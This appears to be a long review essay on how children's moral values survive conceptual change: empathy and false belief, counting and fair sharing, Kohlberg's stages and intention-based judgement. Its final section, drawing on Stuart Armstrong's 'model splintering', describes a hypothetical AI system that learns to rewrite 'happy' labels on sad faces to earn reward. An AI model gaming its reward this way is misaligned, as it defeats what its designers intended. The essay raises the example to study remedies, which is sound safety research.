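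A kind lie isn't always a sign of concern. Gao and colleagues mention a study in which lessons that increased children's empathy did not lead them to tell more kind lies. Older children often say they lied to be polite, and a child can learn good manners without caring much about the person they lie to. Younger children also don't seem to need an understanding of false belief to lie for someone else's benefit. Two studies described in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* found no significant connection between that understanding and preschoolers' lies on behalf of others.

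### Autism and callous-unemotional traits

Psychologists have also looked for people who understand minds but don't care about others, and for people who care but have trouble understanding minds. If both kinds exist, either ability can fail while the other still works. Psychologists call this a double dissociation and treat it as evidence for two separate systems. In 2010, Alice Jones and others compared autistic boys with boys who had callous-unemotional traits, meaning that they showed little guilt or concern for others. The researchers expected the autistic boys to have trouble understanding what other people think, and the callous boys to have trouble caring about what other people feel.

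Research on autism since then has made the contrast less clear. Zimmer's review describes a 1985 experiment by Simon Baron-Cohen and others in which autistic children said that a doll called Sally would look for her marble where it really was, while children with Down's syndrome mostly recognised that she would look in the wrong place. But some autistic children passed in every such study, and many autistic adults do as well as anyone else on tests that ask directly about other people's thoughts. A person can pass these tests by working out the answer slowly and still find conversation difficult, so the results don't establish what autistic people understand in daily life.

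It is also unclear whether caring develops typically in autism. Paz, Roth-Hanania and colleagues (2024) report in *Predicting autism from young Infants' empathic responding* that earlier research found that children who showed less empathy in their second year were more likely to be diagnosed with autism later. But observers judge empathy at that age largely from facial expressions and where the child looks. A toddler who is upset by someone's crying but turns away, or whose face shows little, would get a low score however much she cared.

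The other half of the comparison is also in doubt. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with stronger psychopathic traits, which include callousness, did worse on theory-of-mind tasks about both thoughts and feelings. People who care little about others may pay less attention to what others think, or may try less hard on the tests.

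Caring and mind-reading therefore seem to be partly separate, and probably support each other during development. *Towards a Hierarchical Model of Social Cognition*, a review of brain-imaging research, notes that "empathy" and "theory of mind" each cover various processes that only partly overlap. A narrower comparison, between autistic children who pass false-belief tasks and those who fail, would bear more directly on conceptual change. Happé found that autistic children sometimes need a higher level of language before they pass these tasks. If autistic seven-year-olds who fail Maxi's task comfort a hurt friend as readily as those who pass, their comforting doesn't require the concept of false belief, though other forms of empathy might.

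### Old concern and new objects

A four-year-old who understands Maxi's mistake still thinks of him as a boy who wants chocolate and will be unhappy without it. She has added beliefs to an idea of a person that already included wishes and feelings. She no longer assumes that people act on the world as it really is, but a toddler who pats her crying mother doesn't seem to rely on that assumption. The four-year-old can therefore still feel concern at the same things, such as a crying face or a hand that can't reach. Coexistence fits this best of the four outcomes.

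Replacement is unlikely, because children who understand minds better are slightly kinder. The same evidence counts against relearning. If children lost their concern for others when they grasped false belief, and parents then had to restore it, preschoolers who had recently passed a false-belief test should be less helpful than those who still failed. Qiu and colleagues' figure for children aged six and under suggests the opposite, although age could explain this, since older preschoolers are better at most things, and the figure could miss a brief dip in helpfulness.

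Persistence is harder to judge, because it concerns people whose trouble a child can recognise only with the new concept. For example, a woman might come home smiling because she doesn't yet know that her dog has run away. A two-year-old sees a happy woman, but a five-year-old can feel sorry for her. If the child feels sorry as soon as she understands false beliefs, without anyone telling her that the woman deserves sympathy, her concern has extended to a new kind of trouble by itself. Ding's lessons would be a good way to test this, with the smiling woman in place of the sweets.

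## Number concepts and fair sharing

A child can hardly want two people to have exactly the same number of sweets without some idea of exact number, whereas she can feel sorry for a crying friend without understanding false belief. On Carey's account, children lack the idea of exact number for sets larger than three or four until they are about four years old. They already care about fair shares when they acquire this idea, which adults use to define an equal share. Researchers have also tried to bring about this conceptual change by getting children to count, and have watched how the children then share.

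### How children build number

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey starts with two systems that infants have long before they can talk. One gives them an approximate sense of quantity, and how well it distinguishes two sets depends on the ratio between them. At six months, infants can tell 16 dots from 8 but not 12 from 8, while most preschoolers can do both. The other system tracks individual objects, up to about three. A baby who watches someone put crackers into two containers will crawl to the one with three rather than two, but chooses at random between two and four. Neither system can represent exactly seven, because the first hardly distinguishes seven from eight and the second can't track that many objects.

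In the early 1990s the psychologist Karen Wynn traced how children learn number words. In her main test, now called Give-N, an experimenter asks the child for a certain number of toys. Many children of two and a half can recite the words up to ten, but hand over one toy if the experimenter asks for one and a random handful if she asks for two or five. Some months later they learn what "two" means, and later still "three". Researchers call children at these stages subset-knowers, because they know the meanings of only some of the words they recite. Then, usually at three and a half or four, they can count out five, six or eight toys. They have grasped the cardinal principle, that the last word in a count gives the number of things in the set.

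Children learn the smaller numbers one at a time, but they don't seem to learn "five", "six" and "seven" that way. Carey proposes that a child first memorizes the number words in order without knowing what they mean, and attaches the first few to sets small enough to track. The child then notices that each step along the list corresponds to one more object, and extends this to the rest of the list. Carey counts this as conceptual change because the new system can express numbers that neither of the infant systems could.

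Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel argued in 1978 that the counting principles are innate, and that children only have to learn the words and get better at applying the principles. On this view, a three-year-old who hands over a fistful of toys knows what counting is for but fails to carry it out. Wynn's results are hard to reconcile with this view because the mistakes are so regular. A child who knows "two" reliably gives two toys but fails with larger numbers, even when she can recite the number words well beyond them. Another objection to Carey's account, drawn largely from Fodor, is that a child can't notice that the next word means one more unless she already has the idea of one more. Carey can answer that the child has this idea only for the few objects she can track, and that applying it to every number is the new step.

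That step may also take longer than Give-N suggests. Jara-Ettinger, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks when they learn to count*, cite evidence that learning to count and learning the logic behind it are probably separate processes that happen at around the same time. Young children don't realise, for instance, that a set keeps its exact size when one object is swapped for another, or that its size changes when one is added. A researcher who uses Give-N finds out whether a child can count, but has to assume that she understands the logic. If Gelman and Gallistel are right, there is no change of ontology here, and children who share more evenly once they can count have only become better at a skill.

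### Six stickers, two children

Suppose Mia has six stickers to divide between Leo and Noor. At two, she may be satisfied with a split of five and one, since each of them gets some. At three, she may deal the stickers out, one for Leo and one for Noor, until none are left. This produces equal shares without any counting. Pepper and Hunting (1998), in *Preschoolers' Counting and Sharing*, found no direct relation between preschoolers' skill at dealing and their skill at counting, and thought that children may not see why dealing guarantees equal shares. At four, Mia can count out three for each and check the result. At seven, she may give Noor four stickers and Leo two because Noor did twice as much of the tidying up.

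Giving Noor four stickers and Leo two could therefore seem fair to Mia at age two, unfair at four and fair again at seven, even if she cared about fairness equally at all three ages. In the model of the girl and her dog, her weights would stay the same while her features changed twice. Someone who recorded only how evenly she shared would think she had become fairer and then less fair.

### Equal shares before counting

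Infants seem to expect something like Mia's first rule. In *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, infants of four and nine months reacted when one recipient got two things and the other got nothing, but the nine-month-olds did not react to a split of three and one. *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants* (Schmidt and Sommerville, 2011) suggests that by 15 months infants can tell a split of three and one from two and two. Children apparently refine this expectation more than two years before they grasp the cardinal principle.

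These experiments measure how long infants look, which is as hard to interpret here as it was for false belief. An infant who usually sees adults hand out food evenly might be surprised by an uneven split without minding it. Preschoolers provide better evidence because they can say what they think. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, found that children from three to eight readily said that they and other children should share equally. Many of the youngest can't yet count out a set of five, so they endorse equal shares before they have the concept that would let them define an equal share exactly.

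### Counting and dividing equally

Nadia Chernyak, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues have tested whether counting makes children's sharing more equal. In *Solving the knowledge-behavior gap* (Chernyak, Sandham and colleagues, 2016), 73 children between two and a half and five and a half divided toy dinosaurs between two stuffed animals, with four dinosaurs in one round and six in the other. They then took the Give-N test, in which they put requested numbers of rubber ducks into a pond. The children split the dinosaurs equally 68 per cent of the time. The odds of an equal split were nearly five times as high for children who knew the cardinal principle as for those who didn't. After the researchers allowed for age, the odds were about three times as high, but with so few children the true figure could be anywhere from no difference to nine times as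 high.

In the second experiment, another 92 children divided stickers between themselves and a puppet who, the experimenter said, was feeling very sad. Sharing equally now meant giving up stickers they could have kept, and the share of equal splits fell to 56 per cent. The odds of an equal split were again about five times as high for children who knew the cardinal principle, this time after allowing for age. Age no longer predicted equal sharing once the analysis included counting. In both experiments, the older children seemed to share more equally mainly because more of them could count.

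Counting may help children share equally because it gives them a way to check their work, though it isn't obvious why they would need it. With six stickers, the nearest alternative to an equal split is four and two, which looks lopsided even to someone who can't count, and dealing the stickers out one by one would also work. Chernyak and colleagues accept that even infants can tell one item from three, but conclude that noticing a difference isn't enough to make equal piles. In Motherly's *Why your preschooler isn't sharing*, the researchers add that children who shared equally seemed more aware of how many stickers each side had.

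Of the 81 unequal splits with the puppet, 42 favoured the puppet and 39 favoured the child, so wanting more stickers is unlikely to explain them all. Chernyak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the children were trying to be fair and making errors in both directions. But some children may have been greedy and others sorry for a sad puppet, with neither group aiming for equality. The splits weren't random, since more of them were equal than the third or so expected if children had tossed a coin for each sticker. In Chernyak, Harris and Cordes (2019), *Explaining early moral hypocrisy*, children said they had shared fairly even when they hadn't. This fits an honest mistake better than greed, although a greedy child might say the same.

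The 2019 paper also tested whether counting changes what children think is right. Researchers showed children aged two to five a selfish way and an equal way to share sweets, and asked them to point to the way the sweets ought to be shared. Most chose the equal way, and being able to count made no difference. This suggests that children already valued equal sharing before they could count, and that counting only helped them act on it.

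*Symbolic counting skills promote numerically-sensitive intolerance for selfishness* complicates this. Among 123 children aged two and a half to six, those who had grasped the cardinal principle held a more exact norm and were stricter about people who keep too much. The two results could both be right, because a child with only a rough idea of equality can still prefer an equal split to an obviously selfish one, but needs a finer idea to object to a slightly selfish one. However, children tolerated most forms of generosity whether or not they could count. If counting had taught them that fairness just means equal numbers, they should also have objected to people who gave away too much. Counting seems instead to have sharpened a concern they already had, that nobody should take more than their share.

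Sohail, Dunfield and Chernyak (2021), in *Dissociable Mechanisms for Diverse Prosocial Behaviors*, tested whether children who count well are simply more exact about everything. They gave each of 85 children, aged three to five, ten stickers to share with a sad puppet. In a separate task, another puppet needed five more stickers to finish a puzzle and had knocked ten out of its reach. Better counters came closer to an even split when sharing, but they were no more likely to hand over close to five stickers when helping. This suggests that children use number particularly when they have to balance one person's claim against another's. However, nearly half the children handed the second puppet all ten stickers, perhaps as a polite way of returning what it had dropped, so the helping task may not have measured precision at all.

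The main result was also weaker than in the earlier experiments. Only a third of the children shared exactly five stickers, and counting skill didn't reliably predict which ones did. Among the rest, it predicted how close they came to five, but this depended on the order of the tasks. Poor counters shared more evenly if they did the sharing task first, which Sohail and colleagues had not expected. Researchers have found a link between counting and sharing several times, but its size is uncertain and most of the evidence comes from one group.

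### Getting children to count

All of these results are correlations, which may arise because parents who teach their children to count early also teach them to share. Chernyak, Harris and Cordes (2022), in *A counting intervention promotes fair sharing in preschoolers*, addressed this by changing how much children counted. Across two studies, 316 children aged two and a half to five and a half shared stickers before and after a five-minute activity. Children whose activity involved counting shared more fairly afterwards than a control group did. Number knowledge also predicted fair sharing when the researchers controlled for age, working memory and cognitive control.

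UC Irvine's 2022 news release about the research describes the procedure in more detail. In the first study, with 97 children, the experimenters encouraged counting with pictures of animals. This improved sharing among children who had not yet mastered counting, particularly the older ones, but the sample was small and the researchers had not planned all of these comparisons. In the second study, with 219 children, they made the counting exercise more like the sharing task and asked the children to count the stickers while sharing them.

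This experiment comes closer than anything else in the developmental research to teaching children a concept and observing what happens to a value. But children usually take a year or more to get from understanding "one" to understanding the cardinal principle, and a five-minute lesson is unlikely to have completed that process for many of them. Chernyak describes the lesson as a "behavioral tool", and in the second study the children had that tool available as they shared. The experiment therefore shows that counting makes sharing fairer, but not what happens when a child's concept of number changes. The adults' interest in numbers may also have led the children to think they were expected to make equal piles.

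The children used counting to divide the stickers more equally, though they could have used it to make sure they kept four out of six. They had just as much reason to want stickers as the children in the hide-and-seek experiment, who used their new understanding of false beliefs to win stickers for themselves. This is easiest to explain if the children who counted already wanted equal shares, at least when sharing with a sad puppet.

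### Knowing the rule and paying for it

Counting can't be the whole explanation, because most children can count well by five and many go on sharing unequally for years. All the children Smith and colleagues tested endorsed equal sharing, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds practised it. The younger ones knew what they were doing. When the researchers asked other children to predict how they would share, those aged three to six correctly said they would favour themselves.

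These predictions count against the idea that young children mean to share and then give in to temptation, and scores on a test of self-control didn't explain the change with age. Smith and colleagues conclude that children give the norm more weight as they grow older. In the model, Mia's features could be in place at four while her weight for equality keeps rising until she is eight. *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers* supports the older explanation based on self-control, since preschoolers shared more after being primed to control their behaviour. Self-control may matter for some children in some situations, even if it doesn't explain the trend with age.

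How children share depends on the situation. According to *Merit overrules theory of mind when young children share resources with others*, preschoolers tend to share equally when they have earned something with a partner, but keep more for themselves when they receive it without earning it. The same child can do either without any change in counting ability. The situation may also explain why Chernyak's participants, who were looking at an unhappy puppet, shared equally at a much younger age than those of Smith and colleagues.

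*The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Peter Blake and others, 2015) examines how much children will give up for equality. In 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15, one child could accept or reject an offer of sweets for both, and if she rejected it, neither got any. In every society, by middle childhood, children rejected offers that gave their partner more. Only in Canada, the United States and Uganda did they also come to reject offers that gave themselves more, and they did so later. A child who refuses to get less than her partner may care about equality or may just dislike losing, so refusing to get more is much better evidence of a concern for equality itself. This second kind of refusal appears years after children learn the cardinal principle, and not in every society, so learning to count is not enough to produce it.

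### Bananas and cookies

Older children often give more to whoever worked harder instead of sharing equally. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suspected that learning to count contributes to this, and tested the idea among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian rainforest. Tsimane' children learn to count in the same way as children in industrialised countries, but usually between the ages of five and eight, according to MIT News' *What counts as fair?*. Some seven-year-olds there can count and others cannot, which makes it easier to separate the effects of counting from those of age.

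Seventy children aged 3 to 12 heard about two children whose village had sent them to pick bananas. One worked hard and brought back 18, and the other brought back only four. The participants then divided either four or ten paper cookies between the two as a prize. The researchers left out nine participants who couldn't say who had worked harder and five who gave the harder worker less. Of the remaining children, 23 could count, and 17 of them gave the harder worker more cookies. The other 33 couldn't count; 14 of them gave the harder worker more, and 19 divided the cookies equally. (These figures come from the child-by-child results; the text of the manuscript swaps the 14 and the 19.) Age and years at school didn't predict how the children divided the cookies.

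The estimated difference is large but uncertain. After adjusting for age, the odds of rewarding work were between four and five times as high for children who could count as for those who couldn't, but the plausible range runs from almost no difference to about nineteen times. With four cookies, the difference was too small to be reliable. Each child made only one decision, and something else associated with early counting, such as attentive parents, could have made the children more willing to reward work.

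Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think the children who could count may have been following the same value as younger children, who can't yet turn it into a number of cookies. They cite an experiment in which three-year-olds couldn't divide the reward equally, for example because there was one big cookie and one small one, and gave more to whoever had contributed more. If so, children divide a reward equally when they think somebody deserves more but can't work out how much more.

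The cookie results fit this only partly. A child needs no arithmetic to give three cookies to one person and one to the other, and 9 of the 17 children who couldn't count and had four cookies gave the harder worker extra. The children who could count didn't divide the cookies in proportion to the work. The harder worker had picked 18 of the 22 bananas, so a proportional share of ten cookies would be about eight. Of the eight counters who gave that worker more than five, two gave six, five gave seven and one gave all ten. They seem to have followed a rule like "more for the one who worked more", which a child could understand before she could count. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that children may want a rule they can apply exactly and justify to others, and counting supplies one. Jacobs, Flowers and colleagues (2022), in *Not just what you did, but how*, found that children consider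 a person who counts while sharing fairer than one who doesn't. Counting may therefore become part of what children mean by fairness, as well as a way to achieve it.

Thinking in proportions is harder still. In *Counting promotes proportional moral evaluation in preschool-aged children* (Chernyak, Turnbull and colleagues, 2020), 130 preschoolers judged which of two animals was nicer. In the hardest comparison, one animal gave away one of its two stickers and the other gave two of its eight. Most children preferred the one that gave two. Children who had counted both what each animal owned and what it gave were more likely than the control group to prefer the poorer animal, but counting only what each animal owned did not have this effect. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards judging by proportion. But the effect was no different when both animals gave half their stickers, one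 of two and two of four, so the children may have become more sympathetic to the animal with less without working out any fractions.

Children can also give up strict equality for reasons that have little to do with number. Li and Tomasello (2022) found that children who simply agreed with a partner insisted on equal shares whatever the circumstances, while those who faced disagreement or had to justify their decisions became more willing to take circumstances into account. Pacific Standard's *How Children From Different Societies Divvy Up Rewards* reports that how much children reward merit also depends on where they grow up.

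Chernyak (2023), in *The emergence of young children's tolerance for inequality*, found that older children were less choosy than younger ones about how much extra the harder worker gets. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if counting only made children's ideas of merit more exact. She told 81 American children aged four to eight about pairs of characters who baked ten cookies together, and asked whether various ways of dividing them were OK. When both characters had done the same amount of work, children of all ages objected more as the split became more unequal. When one had done "a lot of the work" and the other "a little bit", the younger children still objected to the extreme splits, but the older ones were much more accepting, even of splits that left the one who had worked less with almost nothing.

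The older children knew more about numbers than the younger ones but used them less. Chernyak suggests that they may have learned that merit justifies inequality before learning to ask how much inequality it justifies, and she notes that they live in a country with large differences in income. If a child says at four that nine cookies to one is not OK, and at eight that it is, she has probably changed her mind about what people deserve.

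## Changes in moral concepts themselves

Children's moral concepts also change, including the ideas they use to judge what a person deserves. The concepts in the earlier examples described things a child cares about, such as dogs, minds and piles of sweets. If she changes her idea of what makes an act wrong, she changes the concept she uses to state her values, so it is less clear what it would mean for those values to survive. At both four and twenty she may say that stealing is wrong, but at four she may mean that adults punish thieves, and at twenty that stealing harms people.

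### Broken cups and a stolen drug

In 1932, Piaget described children's answers to a story about two boys. One broke 15 cups while trying to help his mother, and the other broke a single cup while trying to steal cookies. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) reports that younger children thought the first boy had done worse because he did more damage. From about age ten or eleven, children were more likely to judge the boys by their motives.

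Piaget thought that young children take their rules from adults and learn which acts are wrong by seeing which ones adults punish. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) explains that, in his view, these children judge by outcomes because a bad outcome is the most obvious cause of punishment. He thought that older children work out rules with their friends, which requires them to see things as others do and so draws their attention to what people intend.

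Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, extended this work to adolescents. He began in the 1950s with 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. In his best-known story, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer. A druggist has discovered a medicine that might save her but charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can borrow only half the money. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should have done that, whether he had a right to, and what sentence a judge should give him. Kohlberg was less interested in the boys' answers than in their reasons, which he sorted into stages.

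| Stage | What makes an act right or wrong | A typical answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What authorities forbid and punish | He was wrong, because you go to prison for stealing |
| 2 | A person's own interests, and fair deals | He might steal it if he needs his wife to look after the children |
| 3 | Good motives and concern for people close to you | He was right, because he wanted to save someone he loved |
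| 4 | Laws and duties that keep society working | He meant well, but there would be chaos if everyone did this |
| 5 | Rights that any good society should protect | His wife's right to live matters more than property |

Kohlberg also described a sixth stage, based on universal principles of justice. He later stopped scoring it because he found nobody who reasoned that way consistently.

People at Kohlberg's first and fourth stages usually say that Heinz shouldn't steal because it is against the law. A researcher who recorded only their verdicts would conclude that their respect for the law had persisted, but on Kohlberg's account the reasons behind it had changed completely. He similarly claimed that people at the earlier stages value a life because authorities do, because the person is useful or loved, or because their society says so, and that they don't value it for its own sake until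 the fifth stage.

This is hard to believe of a ten-year-old who loves his mother. The interview measures how well people can justify a judgement. A boy who says Heinz needs someone to look after the children may just have been unable to think of a better reason. If Haidt is right that people come up with reasons after they judge, even a good justification may not show how they reached the judgement.

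### Twenty years of interviews

If the stages are real reorganisations of moral thinking, each person should go through them in order. In two early studies, researchers interviewed the same teenagers every three years. Most stayed at the same stage or moved up by one, but a few seemed to skip a stage or go backwards. Kohlberg decided that his scoring relied too much on what the boys said and too little on how they reasoned. He and his colleagues rewrote the scoring manual and partly redefined the stages, using interviews with seven boys from the original sample.

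They then applied the new scoring to 51 other boys from that sample, whom they had interviewed every three or four years over two decades. Nobody skipped a stage, and only about 6 per cent showed signs of going backwards. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24* summarises the results in a graph. The first two stages decline sharply in early adolescence, the third rises and then falls, and the fourth grows steadily into adulthood. The fourth stage became dominant only when the men were in their twenties and thirties, whereas the old scoring had put this at 16. The fifth stage never became common.

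Kohlberg tested the manual on boys he hadn't used to write it, so the orderly sequence is more than a product of the revision. But the results depend heavily on the manual, since a change in scoring made one stage appear several years later. People also gave reasons from their main stage only about two-thirds of the time. Crain reports that adults in isolated villages rarely go beyond the third stage, so the later changes are not a normal part of growing up everywhere.

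The youngest boys were already ten. By that age, most children have nearly finished building vitalist biology and have long understood false beliefs, so the study can't show what happens to moral thinking while those concepts change. It also doesn't show that the boys lost their earlier moral concepts. When James Rest presented adolescents with arguments from different stages, they understood the lower ones but liked them less, and they preferred the highest they heard, even if they didn't fully understand it. Someone at the fourth stage can still see why Heinz's love for his wife matters, whereas modern chemists no longer use the concept of dephlogisticated air.

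### Wrong even without a rule

Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana dispute the idea that young children equate wrongness with breaking adults' rules. In their social domain theory, children develop separate ideas of morality, which concerns harm and fairness, and of convention, which concerns customs such as what to wear or how to address a teacher. Interviewers test for this distinction by asking whether an act would be all right if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. A child who thinks only about obedience should say that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it. But Smetana reported in 1981 that even three-year-olds distinguish moral rules from conventional ones.

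Heiphetz (2014) reviews evidence that both children and adults make this distinction. She notes that signs of distress can prompt moral judgements, but that people also make such judgements without them. In a related study of how people treat excuses, Proft and Rakoczy (2018) found that both children and adults paid more attention to what a wrongdoer was thinking when the act was a moral wrong than when it broke a convention.

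The two methods may disagree because Kohlberg's is much harder. The child must decide whether Heinz should steal or let his wife die, and then defend the answer, whereas Smetana's questions are about simple acts and need little explanation. A four-year-old may know that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it, but mention punishment when asked why because that is easiest to put into words. If so, her objection to hurting people never depended on her idea of authority and could survive any later change in it. Villarroel's children similarly objected to crushing a flower before they knew that plants are alive.

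### Accidents and failed attempts

Piaget's finding about outcomes has held up better than his explanation of it, though children of three can take intentions into account if the story is simple enough. Cushman and colleagues asked whether the later shift towards intentions involves a new moral concept. At a science museum in Boston, they told 293 children aged four to eight one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt. In one pair, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, while Cliff throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. After each story, the researchers asked whether the boy had wanted to break the mirror and whether he had broken it. They then asked whether he should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy".

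Older children were much more forgiving of accidents. About 70 per cent of children at every age condemned a failed attempt when it was in the first story they heard. Children also answered the questions about naughtiness and punishment differently. When only each child's first answer is counted, 53 per cent would punish the boy who had the accident, but only 34 per cent called him naughty. For the failed attempt, 56 per cent would punish the boy and 77 per cent called him naughty. Four-year-olds showed no such difference between the two questions, but by age eight the gaps for the two stories added up to 46 percentage points.

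Cushman and colleagues suggest that children at first treat *naughty* and *punishable* as a single idea, based largely on outcomes. Children then acquire a new concept of wrongness, based on what a person meant to do, which limits whom they are willing to punish. As evidence, they point out that 52 per cent of children would punish the boy who had the accident when asked about punishment first, but only 30 per cent would after judging whether he was naughty. Asking about punishment first made almost no difference to whether they called him naughty. A better understanding of other minds, or better self-control, should have affected both judgements equally.

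A simpler explanation for some of this is that young children may understand "naughty" better than "punished". In a preliminary test, all the four-year-olds who had followed the story said a boy who broke the mirror on purpose was naughty, but only 70 per cent said he should be punished. If children are partly guessing about punishment, their answers will be less closely related to age and easier to sway with an earlier question. The study also tested different children at each age, so it can't show that any child changed her idea of naughtiness first.

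If Cushman and colleagues are right, the change resembles the splitting of one concept into heat and temperature, except that judging by outcomes never goes away. They give the example of two nannies who each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a hot car. One baby survives because the car's vents happen to be open, and the other dies. Adults tend to consider the nannies equally wrong but would punish the second much more, so the older way of judging coexists with the newer one.

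### Understanding the mistake

Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011) tested whether children excuse a person who acts on a false belief in *The accidental transgressor*. In their scenario, a boy helping his teacher tidy up throws away a paper bag, not knowing that another child's cupcake is inside. In the first experiment, with 162 children aged about three to seven, those who failed a false-belief test were more likely to think the boy had bad intentions. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed were also more willing to punish him.

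But as Ochoa, Rodini and Moses point out in *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children*, most of the five-year-olds knew what the boy believed and still rated his intentions as neutral. Children usually didn't rate them as good until they were seven or eight. Children had to infer the boy's intentions from that story, so Ochoa and colleagues made the intentions explicit. In one story, Bobby finds a kitten in a bucket and a skunk in a bin, and says he wants to make Jacob happy. The animals swap places while Bobby is away, so he gives Jacob the skunk by mistake.

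Five-year-olds who understood Bobby's mistake thought better of him when he meant well than when he meant to upset Jacob but gave him the kitten. Four-year-olds who understood the mistake made this distinction only in a second, simpler study. Neither age group could reliably use Bobby's intentions to decide whether he should get a treat or a timeout. When children explained these decisions, 39 per cent of their reasons mentioned what he was thinking, whether or not they understood false beliefs well, compared with 88 per cent for adults. Children can therefore acquire a new concept of the mind years before they use it in all their moral judgements.

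### Whether the concept was there all along

In *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, Margoni and Surian (2016) argue that children don't need a new moral concept to judge by intentions, because they have had that concept since infancy. They cite an experiment in which eight-month-olds preferred a puppet who tried to help to one who hindered, and liked a failed helper as much as a successful one. They say it would be strange for children to judge by intentions as infants, switch to outcomes as preschoolers and then switch back. They think preschoolers still have the concept but find it hard to ignore the damage done when an adult asks them a direct question.

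Margoni and Surian later tested this on three- to five-year-olds. *Conceptual continuity in the development of intent-based moral judgment* (2020) reports that three-year-olds judged by intentions when the task was simpler and they had practised producing answers. The wording of the question matters too. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) repeated an earlier experiment and got similar results with the original questions. When they reworded one question, the results were dramatically different, according to Neuroscience News' *Study Challenges Widely Held View About Children's Moral Judgement*.

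These results are strong evidence that the usual tasks underestimate preschoolers. The evidence from infants is weaker. Infants who showed no preference between the successful and the failed helper may not have noticed the difference. Spelke's suggestion that infants are just curious about helpers applies here too. Margoni and Surian compare their case to research on infants' understanding of false beliefs, but several findings from that research have been hard to replicate.

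Task difficulty doesn't easily explain why older children separate naughtiness from punishment either, since both questions follow the same story. Still, the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Cushman and colleagues accept that four-year-olds already condemn attempts to do harm. They also suggest that young children automatically dislike acts such as pushing, and that children only later come to the idea that a person who meant no harm did nothing wrong. On either account, children object to deliberate harm throughout, and the main change is in whom they excuse.

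### The happy victimizer

Young children often say that stealing is wrong but that the thief will feel good about it. Psychologists call this the happy victimizer effect. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, researchers told children four stories, in which a child steals another's chocolate, pushes someone off a swing, refuses to share a pencil or doesn't help a child who has fallen. The children said that the behaviour was not okay in 99 per cent of their answers. When asked how they would feel if they had done it themselves, the children described a positive feeling, such as "happy" or "fine", in 42 per cent of their answers and a negative one, such as guilt, in 40 per cent.

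According to *The Role of Social Value Orientation in Chinese Adolescents’ Moral Emotion Attribution*, most children of four or five expect wrongdoers to be happy, and don't expect them to feel bad until age seven or eight. *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a review of research on antisocial behaviour, puts the change a year earlier. Some adolescents and adults still expect wrongdoers to be happy.

The obvious interpretation is that children learn the norm against stealing before they care about it. A four-year-old might know that stealing is wrong in the way she knows that forks go on the left. This fits the behavior of the children who endorsed equal sharing but kept more for themselves. If so, her judgment that stealing is wrong isn't yet a value, and a researcher who counted it as one would date the value several years too early. She might start to care about the norm only after her idea of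 wrongness had changed, in which case the value never had to survive that change.

But the question is about the thief, who wanted chocolate and now has some. A child who predicts feelings from wishes will say that he is happy, however sorry she feels for the victim. Toddlers already show concern for people in distress, so four-year-olds are unlikely to feel nothing for the victim. They probably just don't think of the victim when asked about the thief. Still, their answers seem to reflect more than a misunderstanding. *When Being Bad Feels Good* cites an analysis of 42 studies, with over 8,000 participants, which found that the feelings people expect after doing right or wrong are related to how antisocially they behave. The analysis can't show which comes first, and its participants were aged 4 to 20, so the link may be weaker among the youngest.

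### When "well-behaved" splits in two

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong is interested in what happens to a goal when the concept that defines it breaks apart. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP interview with Filan, he calls this break "model splintering" and extending the concept across it "concept extrapolation". Sometimes only one new concept can replace the old one, as with energy after relativity. In other cases more than one can, as with the everyday idea of temperature, whose successors are a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

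Armstrong also gives the example of a well-behaved child in a stable society who learns, usually in early adolescence, that being lawful and being good are different things. Her idea of being well-behaved has split, and she has to decide which part to follow. The decision is harder because adults probably used the word "good" for both when she was younger.

The model of the girl and her dog shows why her upbringing can't settle this. Let L be 1 if an act is lawful and 0 if it isn't, and let G do the same for whether it is good. Her new value could be

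V = a·L + (1 − a)·G

for any a between 0 and 1. Suppose that every act her parents praised, such as telling the truth, was both lawful and good, and every act they punished was neither. Then V is 1 for all the praised acts and 0 for all the punished ones, whatever a is. A girl who cares only about the law fits this record as well as one who cares only about goodness. They disagree about Heinz, whose theft is unlawful but, let us say, good, so that V is 1 − a. More praise for telling the truth would not bring them any closer. Something else has to decide, such as which feature she notices more easily or what people tell her about cases like his.

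Armstrong divides the task into generating candidates for the new concept and then choosing among them. His example for the first step is an AI system that gets a reward for pictures labelled "happy". Every smiling face in its training has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". Later the system learns to change the writing, so it can produce a sad face with "happy" on it. It should now recognise that the reward could have been for the smile or for the word. A picture has hundreds of features that could vary independently, so the candidates worth considering depend on what the system encounters. In the same way, Heinz's theft separates what is lawful from what is good, and Jack's broken mirror separates intention from outcome.

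For the second step, the system could ask people which candidate they meant, or act cautiously by trying to satisfy both. Armstrong considers a system whose goal might be to make people happy (R₁) or to make videos of happy people (R₂). If it maximises log R₁ + log R₂, it can't neglect either one, because the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero. It would make a lot of videos, but also make a lot of people happy. People do something similar when they first hear a moral dilemma and look for a third option that avoids the conflict. Kohlberg's story rules this out, since Heinz has already tried to borrow the money and to bargain.

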